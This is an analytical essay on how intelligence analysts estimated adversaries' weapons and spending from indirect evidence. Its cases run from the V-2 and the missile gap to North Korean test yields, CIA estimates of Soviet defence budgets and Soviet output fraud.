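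Photographs taken the following month seemed to support the claim that the rocket was heavy. They showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet wide at Peenemünde, a German research station on the Baltic coast. British experts tended to assume the fuel was cordite, a solid propellant. A cylinder of that size packed with cordite would weigh about 65 tons, so an estimate of 60 to 100 tons was reasonable if they were right about the fuel. In fact the rocket burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, and much of its body was tanks that were empty until just before launch.

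An exaggerated weight of 60 tons or more led Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to doubt a German rocket that really existed. He thought a rocket that heavy was so impractical that he suspected a hoax to hide some other weapon. R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, replied that the Germans would hardly stage a hoax that might get one of their most important research stations bombed.

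In a 1947 lecture, which the CIA later reprinted as *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones described the evidence that convinced him. A clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent a circular about petrol coupons to the air force's research stations, apparently listing the stations in order of importance. Peenemünde was listed above stations the British already knew were important. The clerk was very unlikely to be trying to deceive the British, because he had no reason to think they would see his list.

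In the lecture, Jones said the rocket experts had estimated that the rocket weighed 80 tons and had a ten-ton warhead, while his own estimate was 12 tons with a one-ton warhead. Documents from the time show that British intelligence reached the lower figures late. The June 1943 report in German History in Documents and Images put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, Jones reported as late as 16 July 1944 that craters suggested a warhead of three to seven tons. He gave the 12-ton and one-ton figures on 10 August.

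Wreckage and captured documents helped correct earlier overestimates of the V-2's weight. In June 1944 a test rocket went astray and landed in Sweden, where two British officers examined the remains and found hints that it used liquid oxygen. Polish agents collected fragments of other test rockets, and Allied troops captured documents in Normandy. When Jones and his colleagues reviewed the evidence assuming that the rocket used liquid oxygen, most of the contradictions disappeared. Engineers who rebuilt the Swedish rocket soon confirmed the lower weights. The real V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons, with a warhead of just under one ton. The first to hit Britain landed in west London on 8 September and killed three people.

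Jones concluded that intelligence services should treat a technical expert as one more source. An expert can report what the laws of nature allow, but not what the enemy has chosen to build. In late 1943, ten of a committee's eleven members agreed that a rocket of the size shown in the photographs could carry up to 15 tons for 130 miles. This was an estimate of what was possible, much like the early American projections of how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* deploy.

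### The MiG-25

Western analysts overestimated the MiG-25, a Soviet fighter, partly because of its real capabilities. It was extremely fast and, as National Security Journal's *The Day the U.S. Got a Secret Russian MiG-25 Fighter* notes, held numerous records. 19FortyFive's *The Day a MiG-25 Foxbat Landed in Japan Changed the F-15 Forever* says that analysts who first saw it in 1967 had little hard data and filled the gaps with worst-case assumptions, such as that its airframe was made of titanium, which is strong, light and heat-resistant.

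Speed records are weak evidence about how well an aircraft turns, how far it can fly or what its radar can detect, and designers may have sacrificed all of these for speed.

In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 to Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American experts spent three weeks examining the aircraft. Time's *Intelligence Bonanza or Bust* (1976) reports that they found a crude, early version of an aircraft designed about 15 years earlier to shoot down the B-70, a supersonic American bomber. According to 19FortyFive, the MiG-25 was mostly steel and had limited agility, and its engines were suited to short dashes. HistoryNet says its radar was powerful but had a range of only about 56 miles and could not detect aircraft flying below 500 metres.

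Discounting the records would not have prevented the mistake, because the aircraft really was fast. The examination in Japan revealed the weaknesses of only an early model. The Soviet Union could have given later models better radar or engines, and the experts would have needed other evidence to find out.

### Russian missiles in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have used markings on Russian missiles much as the embassy analysts used those on German weapons. Most of the published work concerns the Kh-101, a cruise missile that Russian bombers launch. Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia's Kh-101 Production Capacity* (December 2022) used serial numbers and other data from 16 downed missiles to study how fast Russia was making them. Euromaidan Press' *How many air-launched Kh-101 missiles Russia is able to produce* (2023) reports that study's conclusion that production might be higher than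 before the full-scale invasion.

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of Kh-101 cruise missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv on 23 November 2022. It found that Russia had made one that summer and another after September, according to Ukrinform's *Russia attacking Ukraine with missiles manufactured this autumn*. These dates disproved any claim that Western sanctions had stopped production altogether. The organisation kept finding missiles that Russia had used within two months of making them. In *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks*, it suggests that such quick use is probably a sign of strain in production and component supply.

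Damien Spleeters, deputy director of operations at Conflict Armament Research, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the missiles' production dates implied serious problems with Russia's stocks, and that the pressure on production "might not be indefinitely sustainable". If Russia fires its oldest missiles first, a short wait between production and use means a small stock. For example, if a factory makes 45 missiles a month and each waits two months, about 90 are waiting at any time. But if Russia fires its newest missiles first, it could have 90 new ones waiting and hundreds of older ones in reserve for another war. Analysts can't tell which is true from the dates alone.

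Ruggles and Brodie describe a case where the same kind of evidence was easier to interpret. During the war, prisoners and intelligence reports suggested that Germany was short of ammunition. The analysts compared the dates on captured ammunition with when the army was using it, and for most types the delay was long enough to show that Germany had plenty. The shortages came from local transport problems. Old ammunition at the front is good evidence that a stock exists, but new missiles there are weaker evidence that one doesn't.

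Russia was still making Kh-101s more than three years later. In June 2026 Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, a researcher at a Ukrainian state weapons institute, said that Russia was producing 40 to 50 a month and using them almost immediately, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's Kh-101 missiles become deadlier, debris analysis shows* (2026). Zaruba works for one side in the war, so his figure also needs checking. If it is roughly right, recent production dates are consistent with a steady supply from the factory and don't show that Russia is about to run out.

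Russia has also tried to hide the evidence. Kyiv Post reports that Russia ground the serial numbers off its missiles from early 2023 and later marked them with random-looking codes of up to 13 digits. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news site, studied the code on a missile shot down on 2 January 2024 and argued that one digit indicated production in the last quarter of 2023. To test that reading, analysts would need codes from several missiles whose production dates they knew from other evidence.

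A missile can't be older than its newest original part, so one built with an electronic chip made in September 2023 can't have been assembled that August. The embassy analysts dated V-2s this way, placing each rocket's assembly between the latest date on its parts and the day it fell. A missile's design may also indicate its age. Gary Somerville, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute, said in RUSI's *Russia Caught Trying to Conceal Key Detail About Its Cruise Missiles* that Kh-101s made since the invasion have improvements that make them easy to tell from older ones. He also suggested that Russia might be removing the serial numbers to mask its rate of production. Grinding off the numbers can therefore prevent analysts from estimating how many missiles Russia has made, but they can still tell which ones are new.

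## Photographs, parades and seismic readings

During the Cold War, American analysts studied Soviet intercontinental missiles through speeches, radar tracks of test flights, and photographs from aircraft and later satellites. They had no captured missiles to take apart or serial numbers to compare. Their best-known mistake with this evidence was the missile gap, and declassified documents now show how they made it.

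### How "serial" production became "mass" production

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and the announcement was true. Over the next 18 months Khrushchev described the missile's production in stronger and stronger terms. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959) lists the changes:

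- In November 1957 he spoke simply of the "production" of ICBMs.
- In November 1958 he said that production had been "successfully set up".
- On 27 January 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had organised "serial" production.
- On 13 February 1959 he said that it had mastered serial production.

Khrushchev gave no number of missiles. A Soviet engineer visiting the United States explained that serial production was a stage between building prototypes and mass production. A factory finishing one missile a month might honestly be described as in serial production. Part of the exaggeration came from translation. The official Soviet translators rendered the Russian word as "serial" in January but as "volume" in February. By November 1959, when American intelligence agencies quoted Khrushchev's speech of 5 February, the phrase had become "mass production".

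Another Soviet official, a delegate called Usachev, went further in private. At a dinner in December 1958, he told an American that Soviet ICBMs were in mass production and that the country had more than a token number of operational bases. CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM capability* (1959) also reports that he had said a year earlier that the Soviet Union already had enough ICBMs to destroy the United States, and that 50 to 100 "are enough". The Soviet Union had no operational ICBMs on either date.

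According to Time's *Shooting Match*, Khrushchev also told an American reporter that anyone who doubted Soviet rockets should agree to a "peaceful rocket contest". He could have won such a contest with only a few good missiles.

In early 1959 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied missiles, asked the Foreign Broadcast Information Service for its analysis of the speeches. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor wrote a paper in June assessing that analysis. They accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun to mass-produce ICBMs, as Inlow had already done in a January memorandum for the White House. In 1960 Gallagher and Southard began *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, their own study of Khrushchev's statements, by taking the "rapid growth of Soviet ICBM capabilities" for granted.

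The analysts had some reason to trust Soviet announcements. CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) noted that earlier statements like the TASS one had generally reflected real performance or an assured capability. But that record covered announcements of tests, which American radar and other instruments could often check. It gave much less reason to trust claims about factory output, which outsiders couldn't verify.

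### From ten missiles to 500 and back

That 1957 paper was a *National Intelligence Estimate* (NIE), a formal joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

In August 1958 the agencies moved the dates back. Their new estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (since published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian), put the first ten missiles in 1959. By that estimate, the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The agencies admitted they had no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 "arbitrarily"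 to illustrate what Soviet industry could do. The CIA (1958) repeated the warning that November.

From February 1960, the agencies estimated what the Soviet Union would probably deploy, and counted launchers instead of missiles. The table gives their main estimates, the Air Force's separate ones, and the numbers that later analysis established.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
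| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The main figures for August 1960 are the CIA's, as given in Parkinson and Potter and in the agency's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The figure of 10 to 25 launchers in the last estimate is for September 1961 itself.

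The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. In June 1961, when the agencies no longer had to forecast the number, their estimate was still 12 to 25 times too high. The Army and Navy were closer, putting the number at "a few". The September estimate was probably still too high, but its forecast for mid-1963 was right.

Historians disagree slightly about the early Soviet ICBM deployments. Thielmann gives two ICBMs at the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter give four launchers from the middle of that year. They may differ on whether to count launch pads at the test range, but the discrepancy is tiny compared with the error in the missile-gap estimates.

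### Why analysts expected so many

The analysts based their forecasts largely on industrial capacity. In February 1960 they assumed that one factory was making ICBMs for the low end of their range and that two were for the high end. But a factory's capacity doesn't show how much of it the owner will use for a particular purpose, and the same is true of the size of an AI data centre in a satellite image.

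The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was hard to deploy in large numbers. It weighed about 500,000 pounds (230 tonnes), its very cold liquid propellant could not stay in the tanks for long, and each site needed a great deal of supporting equipment. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

Parkinson and Potter say the main flaw in the February 1960 estimate was the failure to discover this decision. They say the analysts had relied on their strongest evidence, that the Soviets kept testing the SS-6. Analysts would expect continued testing before a large deployment, but a country might also keep testing a rocket to learn from it or to use it in space, and the SS-6 did become the main Soviet space launcher.

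Without other evidence, a pause in the tests was just as ambiguous. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes a long gap in ICBM testing in 1958–59. The Air Force took it to mean that the missile worked and deployment was under way. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the Soviets had stopped to fix problems.

The analysts corrected some of their assumptions. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", and most of the agencies stopped assuming it was a crash effort. But to forecast how many missiles the Soviets would build, they still had to guess what the missiles were for. The Air Force thought Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority, while most other analysts expected them to settle for a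 force large enough to deter an attack or strike first if war seemed imminent.

In a June 1961 annex, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that it relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet planning to estimate missile strength than to estimate bomber strength. According to another 1961 text published by the Office of the Historian, the figure of 50 to 100 launchers depended on the belief that the Soviets had been steadily deploying their first ICBM for several years.

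### When photographs show no missiles

American U-2 spy planes began photographing parts of the Soviet Union in 1956. By April 1960, a working group had examined the evidence on about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated none as probable and four as possible. It left twelve undetermined and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

Analysts explained the lack of sites by noting that the U-2s had not covered large areas of the country. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day describes how these unexamined areas helped sustain the Air Force's higher claims. The explanation was reasonable for a few hidden missiles but much less so for hundreds.

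Suppose photographs cover 20% of the areas where launch sites are likely, and analysts can recognise any site in them. If the country has eight launchers at one site, the photographs have an 80% chance of missing it. If it has 200 launchers at 25 scattered sites, the chance of missing them all is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. Finding no sites would favour the small force by about 210 to 1.

The evidence is weaker if analysts don't know what a site looks like. If they would recognise only half of the sites in the photographs, their effective coverage is 10%. The chance of missing all 25 sites then rises to about 7%, and finding nothing favours the small force by only about 12 to 1. If the Soviets had deliberately placed every site outside the photographed areas, the calculation would not apply.

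Proctor and Inlow also looked for signs of construction. American contractors had told them what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and from this Inlow estimated that deploying 500 Soviet missiles would require up to half a million construction workers and many factories. Parkinson and Potter say that gaps in the photographs could not explain why there were no signs of activity on this scale. Yet in August 1960 the CIA still expected 400 launchers by mid-1963.

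American intelligence agencies lost an important source in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected sites, and American flights over the country ended. In August an American satellite returned its first usable photographs, and in December another photographed an ICBM site. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told American and British officers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically nonexistent.

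Satellite photographs from June and July 1961 then identified two ICBM complexes. Sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, so analysts knew what to look for and could rule out many places they had suspected. In September they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the likely deployment areas. Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, with the upper end allowing for some undetected sites. The Office of the Historian has also published the estimate. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the missile gap turned out to be in America's favour.

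### Better estimates from the same evidence

British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American analysts did, although the two had very similar raw intelligence, and perhaps the same material. Greater skill at interpretation may not explain this, because for most of the period the British did rather poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. The two countries' analysts began with different assumptions, and the British assumptions evidently worked better for ICBMs than for the shorter-range missiles.

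American analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missile force, although they had overestimated its ICBM force. In February 1960 they expected it to deploy 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles by mid-1961 and then stop, but it eventually deployed 709. Garthoff thinks the analysts paid too much attention to weapons that could reach the United States and misunderstood why Soviet leaders gave such priority to targeting nearby NATO bases.

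Khrushchev had a large force of medium-range missiles, but not the large ICBM force that Americans feared. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that he had 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, mostly within range of European targets. They also noted that Soviet propaganda had promoted an image of great ICBM strength. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treats the use of ICBMs for political pressure as an attempt to deceive the West.

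One of Khrushchev's other claims was more accurate than the American estimate. In January 1960 he said the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members and that he would cut them by a third. The latest American estimate was 4,325,000, about 19% higher. He had a motive to exaggerate, because a larger starting number would make the cut look bigger. But when Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a new study, the agencies concluded that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". The armed services' estimates had depended on weak evidence about how many people served in each unit.

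### Parades, flypasts and films

A government that displays a weapon chooses what observers see, so the display is also a claim. On 7 November 1958, for example, a regional Soviet radio station reported that "intercontinental rockets" had passed through Minsk in a parade. The Soviet Union had no operational ICBMs at the time, so the announcer was probably describing shorter-range missiles or models. Spectators could confirm that the objects were large but could not determine their range.

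The Aviation Day flypast in Moscow in July 1955 contributed to fears of a *bomber gap*, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range bombers. According to the usual account, ten new heavy bombers passed the spectators, turned round out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28 aircraft when there were only 18.

Even if the story is true, it can explain only a small part of the error. Counting 28 aircraft instead of 18 would inflate the count by a factor of about 1.6. American agencies went on to project 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft. The projections were 3.5 to 4 times the actual number, even with the tankers included. Garthoff attributes the error to poor information about Soviet aviation and wrong assumptions about how many bombers the Soviets would want. U-2 photographs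 of aircraft factories helped the CIA correct it by 1958.

A North Korean film from March 2022 is harder to interpret. On 24 March North Korea launched a missile that rose to about 6,200 kilometres and came down about 1,100 kilometres away. State media said it was the Hwasong-17, a very large new ICBM, and showed Kim Jong Un supervising its launch. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the missile was a Hwasong-15, an older type first tested in 2017.

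Shadows in the film suggested to analysts that it was shot in the morning, but radar had detected the launch in mid-afternoon. The film also showed clear skies, although the launch site had been cloudy. South Korean officials reported that the launched missile had two engine nozzles, like a Hwasong-15, whereas the Hwasong-17 has four. They suspected that North Korea had used footage of a Hwasong-17 that exploded soon after launch on the morning of 16 March, and that it wanted to cover up that failure.

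The shadows and clouds are good evidence that at least part of the film didn't show the launch on 24 March. They don't establish which missile flew that afternoon, because a film crew might use better footage from another day even if the same type of missile flew on both days. The nozzle count is more relevant, but outsiders had to trust the officials who reported it. Japan continued to say the missile was probably a new type.

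Foreign radars tracked the flight, confirming that it took place. To climb 6,200 kilometres, a missile must be travelling at nearly 8 kilometres a second when its engines stop, which is fast enough to reach the United States on a flatter path. But the same missile can go faster with a lighter load. The Hwasong-15 had reached an altitude of about 4,500 kilometres in 2017, and a modified one with a lighter load might have gone higher. The radar data therefore couldn't establish which missile had flown, or show that it could carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States.

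In November 2022 North Korea launched another missile to an altitude of about 6,000 kilometres, and outside analysts generally accepted that it was a Hwasong-17. If South Korea was right about the March launch, North Korea had claimed a successful Hwasong-17 flight about eight months too early.

### How analysts measure an explosion from far away

An underground nuclear test sends waves through the Earth, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record them. Seismologists use the size of these waves to calculate a magnitude, and then estimate the explosion's *yield*, the energy it released. They express yield in kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy from about 1,000 tonnes of the explosive TNT. The usual formula is:

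magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield)

The constants *a* and *b* come from earlier explosions whose yields are known. To find an unknown yield, the seismologist rearranges the formula:

yield = 10^((magnitude − a) ÷ b)

The logarithm makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors. If *b* is 0.75, raising the magnitude by 0.1 raises the estimated yield by about 36%.

The constants vary between test sites because hard rock usually transmits more of an explosion's energy as seismic waves than soft, porous rock does, and because hot rock deeper in the Earth absorbs more of the waves than cooler rock does. For Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in what is now Kazakhstan, seismologists have used *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75. A published formula for the American test site in Nevada has *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81.

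On 6 January 2016 North Korea announced that it had tested its first hydrogen bomb. On 3 September 2017 it announced another hydrogen bomb test, this time of a weapon meant for an ICBM. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors nuclear tests, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) gave somewhat different magnitudes. The two sets of constants turn them into these yields:

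| Test | Magnitude | Yield with Semipalatinsk constants | Yield with Nevada constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2016 | 4.85 (CTBTO) | 3.4 kilotons | 14 kilotons |
| January 2016 | 5.1 (USGS) | 7.4 kilotons | 29 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.1 (CTBTO) | 158 kilotons | 491 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.3 (USGS) | 293 kilotons | 868 kilotons |

For the same magnitude, the choice of constants changes the estimated yield by a factor of three or four, while using one monitoring organisation's magnitude instead of the other's changes it by a factor of about two.

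The North Korean site has hard granite, so the Semipalatinsk constants are probably the better choice, but they aren't exact either. Depth also matters, because a deeper explosion usually produces a smaller magnitude for the same yield. Japan's final estimate for the 2017 test was 160 kilotons, while South Korea, which had measured a lower magnitude, initially estimated 50. Researchers later used satellite radar to measure how the mountain above the test had moved. They combined this with seismic data and estimated a yield of 120 to 304 kilotons, which excludes both Nevada figures.

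Analysts can compare the yields of two tests at the same site more reliably than they can estimate either yield. The constant *a* cancels out, so the ratio of the yields depends only on *b* and the difference in magnitude. On the USGS figures, North Korea's September 2017 test was 1.2 magnitude units larger than its January 2016 test. The later explosion was about 40 times as powerful with the Semipalatinsk value of *b*, or 30 times with the Nevada value. These ratios assume similar depth and local rock, but the yield had clearly increased greatly.

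Using the wrong constants can also make an honest government appear to be cheating. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk should have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada constants would estimate its yield at about 467 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets had broken the treaty. When American officials accused the Soviet Union of likely violations in the 1980s, they had adjusted for the difference between the sites, but many seismologists argued that the adjustment was too small.

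A country can hide part of a bomb's yield by detonating it in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. An estimate that assumes the bomb was packed tightly in rock would then be too low.

### What yield cannot show about a bomb

An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from *fission*, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In a two-stage hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion triggers a second stage that gets much of its energy from *fusion*, the joining of light nuclei. An intermediate design, the *boosted* bomb, uses a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient.

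The January 2016 explosion was small for a two-stage bomb. Even the highest yield in the table, 29 kilotons, is well within the range of ordinary fission bombs. The explosion was also about as strong as North Korea's 2013 test, which North Korea had not called a hydrogen bomb. Most outside experts therefore doubted its claim to have tested one in 2016. But a low yield could come from a two-stage bomb whose second stage failed, or from a boosted bomb that North Korea loosely called a hydrogen bomb.

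The September 2017 test made the claim much more believable, because a yield of 150 kilotons or more is easier to reach with two stages. It wasn't proof, because a large fission or boosted bomb could also have produced the North Korean explosion. In 1952 the United States tested a bomb of about 500 kilotons that used only fission. Radioactive particles from a test can reveal more about the bomb's design, but a deep underground explosion may release only a little gas. Some gases can show that an explosion was nuclear without showing whether the bomb had a second stage.

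Hours before the 2017 test, state media published photographs of Kim inspecting a peanut-shaped metal object and said it was a hydrogen bomb that could fit on an ICBM. The shape was plausible for a two-stage weapon, but the object could have been an empty model. The seismic readings couldn't show whether the device that exploded was the one in the photographs or whether it was light enough for a missile to carry.

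## Output statistics, budgets and purchasing records

Analysts also look for spending on hidden forces in government accounts, but the government being studied usually writes those accounts. In 1975 the Soviet Union published a defence budget of about 17 billion rubles, slightly less than in 1970. According to the Hoover Institution, Soviet leaders had been reporting cuts in military spending since the 1960s to make their disarmament proposals more convincing, while secretly continuing to increase it. For 1968, by contrast, the government announced a rise of about 15%, but Western specialists thought the real rise was about half that.

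The CIA didn't believe the published total, so it built its own from the parts.

### Counting the forces and pricing them

In the *building-block method*, analysts count everything an army has or buys in a year, estimate a price for each item, and add up the results. The counts come from the kinds of evidence described earlier, such as satellite photographs. The prices are harder to find. In this invented example, the analysts get the counts right but later learn that weapons cost three times what they had assumed:

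| Item | Number | Cost at the old prices | Cost at the new prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tanks | 1,000 | 300 million | 900 million |
| New aircraft | 100 | 300 million | 900 million |
| Soldiers' pay | 500,000 | 600 million | 600 million |
| Total | | 1,200 million | 2,400 million |

The estimated budget has doubled, although the army has the same tanks, aircraft and soldiers as before. If the country's total output is worth 20,000 million, the estimated share spent on defence has risen from 6% to 12%.

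A total built in this way can also show that a forecast is unrealistic. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren describes how the agency's economists priced the fighter aircraft and missiles that one National Intelligence Estimate expected the Soviet Union and China to produce. They concluded that the numbers were too high, because producing so many would have slowed the growth of heavy industry and required a far larger electronics industry than anyone expected. Like the engine count in the missile example, their calculation set a ceiling on what a country could build.

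### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA announced that it had been underestimating the cost of Soviet defence. The table gives its old and new figures, with spending in constant 1970 prices. Gross national product (GNP) is the total value of what a country produces in a year.

| | Estimate in 1975 | Estimate in 1976 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion rubles |
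| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion rubles |
| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | less than 8% | 11–13% |

According to Noren, about 90% of the increase in the ruble estimate came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The CIA left its assessment of the size and capabilities of Soviet forces unchanged, but it now believed that Soviet industry used far more resources to make each weapon than it had thought. The near doubling of the estimated defense share of GNP was therefore evidence that existing forces were more expensive, not that there were twice as many missiles.

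Most of the correction fell on weapons and construction. In 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, had told Congress that these accounted for about 20% of Soviet defence spending in 1972. After the revision, the agency put their share at about 40% for the years since 1970. The estimated total had also risen, so the new figures for weapons and construction were about four times the old ones.

Some people in the Pentagon had suspected an error. A 1975 Pentagon memorandum argued that defence probably took 10 to 20% of Soviet GNP, rather than the 6 to 8% estimated in past CIA studies. Even so, the size of the revision damaged trust in the estimates in the Pentagon and among senators. Noren regrets that this happened just as the CIA was getting much better at counting Soviet forces.

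The agency soon made a different mistake. Until 1982 it kept reporting that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. It then looked again and found that spending on new weapons had been flat since about 1975, and that growth in total spending had slowed. A later report by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, put total growth at about 2% a year. An analyst who assumes 4.5% growth for seven years when the true rate is 2% will end up with a figure about 18% too high, even if the starting figure was right.

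Senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department resisted the correction because President Ronald Reagan was then building up American forces. So the people receiving an estimate may also prefer a particular answer. The Pentagon had used comparisons of Soviet and American spending to argue for larger budgets, and it lost interest in them when the Soviet figure fell below the American one.

### Why the choice of currency matters

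To compare two countries' forces, an analyst has to price both in the same currency, and which country comes out ahead can depend on the currency. Suppose country A has 4 million soldiers and buys 1,000 missiles, while country B has 2 million soldiers and buys 2,000 missiles. In dollars, a soldier costs $10,000 a year and a missile $10 million. In rubles, a soldier costs 1,000 a year and a missile 10 million. Country A's total is then higher in dollars, at $50 billion to $40 billion, but country B's is higher in rubles, at 22 billion to 14 billion.

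| | Country A | Country B | A as a share of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost in dollars | 50 billion | 40 billion | 125% |
| Cost in rubles | 14 billion | 22 billion | 64% |

Both answers are valid. Pricing in dollars gives a lot of weight to soldiers, and A has more of them. The Soviet Union also looked stronger in dollars than in rubles. The CIA later calculated that Soviet defence activities from 1973 to 1987 were 21% larger than American ones in dollars, but only 7% larger in rubles. The two measures differed much more for the whole economy in 1955, when Soviet GNP was 53% of the American level in dollars and 27% in rubles.

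### How good were the CIA's estimates?

In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet defence budget was 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the 20.2 billion published the year before. The earlier official figures had therefore been far too low, as the CIA had always said. But Gorbachev's figure was unaudited, and Western analysts thought it was still too low. A Soviet document from 1982 gives even higher figures than Western analysts had proposed, but nobody has fully established that it is authentic.

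Outside economists disagreed about the CIA's record. A committee chaired by James Millar reviewed it for Congress and praised most of the agency's work on economic growth, but thought its defence estimates relied on little data and questionable methods. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, gave the agency a "strong C" for accuracy. He thought Soviet GNP was at most 30% of the American level, while the CIA had said about 50%, and that defence took about 25% of Soviet GNP, while the CIA had said 11 to 15%.

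These two criticisms may be partly the same. If the CIA estimated defence spending correctly but overestimated Soviet output by as much as Wolf suggests, correcting the output figure would raise a defence share of 15% to 25%. Noren thinks realistic corrections would not bring Soviet GNP below 40% of the American level. He helped to write a history of the defence estimates and defends them, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he admits that the agency was late to notice the slowdown.

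### The law of equal cheating

To work out what share of its output the Soviet Union spent on defence, analysts also needed to know its total output, which Soviet managers had a strong reason to exaggerate. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009), a factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus that was usually 20 to 50% of basic salary. Managers therefore reported goods that didn't exist, a practice so common that Russians had a word for the fictional goods, *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

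In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that managers' exaggeration of output need not distort the growth rate. He saw no reason to think that managers cheated more in one year than in another. If they didn't, reported output would be too high every year, but the exaggeration would cancel out when an economist compared two years. Other economists called this the *law of equal cheating*.

Suppose true output grows 4%, from 100 to 104. If the inflation factor is 1.5 in both years, the government reports 150 and then 156, which is also 4% growth. But if the factor rises slightly in the second year, to 1.55, the government reports 161.2, and growth appears to be 7.5%, almost double the true rate.

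The effect reverses when the exaggeration shrinks. If true output grows by another 4% in the third year and the factor returns to 1.5, the government reports about 162.2, and growth appears to be only 0.6%. A government that wants to report 7.5% growth every year while the economy grows by 4% must exaggerate more each year. After ten years, the factor would need to be about 2.1.

Nove had no hard evidence for his law, and the economist Gregory Grossman complained that it sat on an "unmerited throne". Grossman expected managers to cheat more when their plans were more ambitious. Harrison later tested such objections in the archives of the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated members for misconduct. He found 88 cases of false accounting between 1943 and 1962 that investigators considered proven. The cases came in three waves, during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and their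 number fell to nearly zero after each.

Harrison thinks the waves were real, though police campaigns in which investigators looked harder could also have produced them. A crackdown should pick up more petty cases and make the average case smaller, but in these records the average case got larger in the years with more cases. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had paid too little attention to the warning signs.

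The wave of 1960 fits Grossman's explanation. Khrushchev had decided that the Soviet Union should match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million to more than 20 million tons. Officials in Riazan province promised to lead the way. Officials there and elsewhere slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as complete, and passed the same meat between provinces to count it again. The scheme collapsed in January 1961, and the party chief of Riazan shot himself.

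Harrison's cases can't give an inflation factor for the whole economy. The average fraud covered 22% of the plan, but these were cases serious enough to reach Moscow, and former Soviet officials described most false reports as small. The cases do show that the amount of cheating changed over time, so the law of equal cheating is unsafe for comparing particular years.

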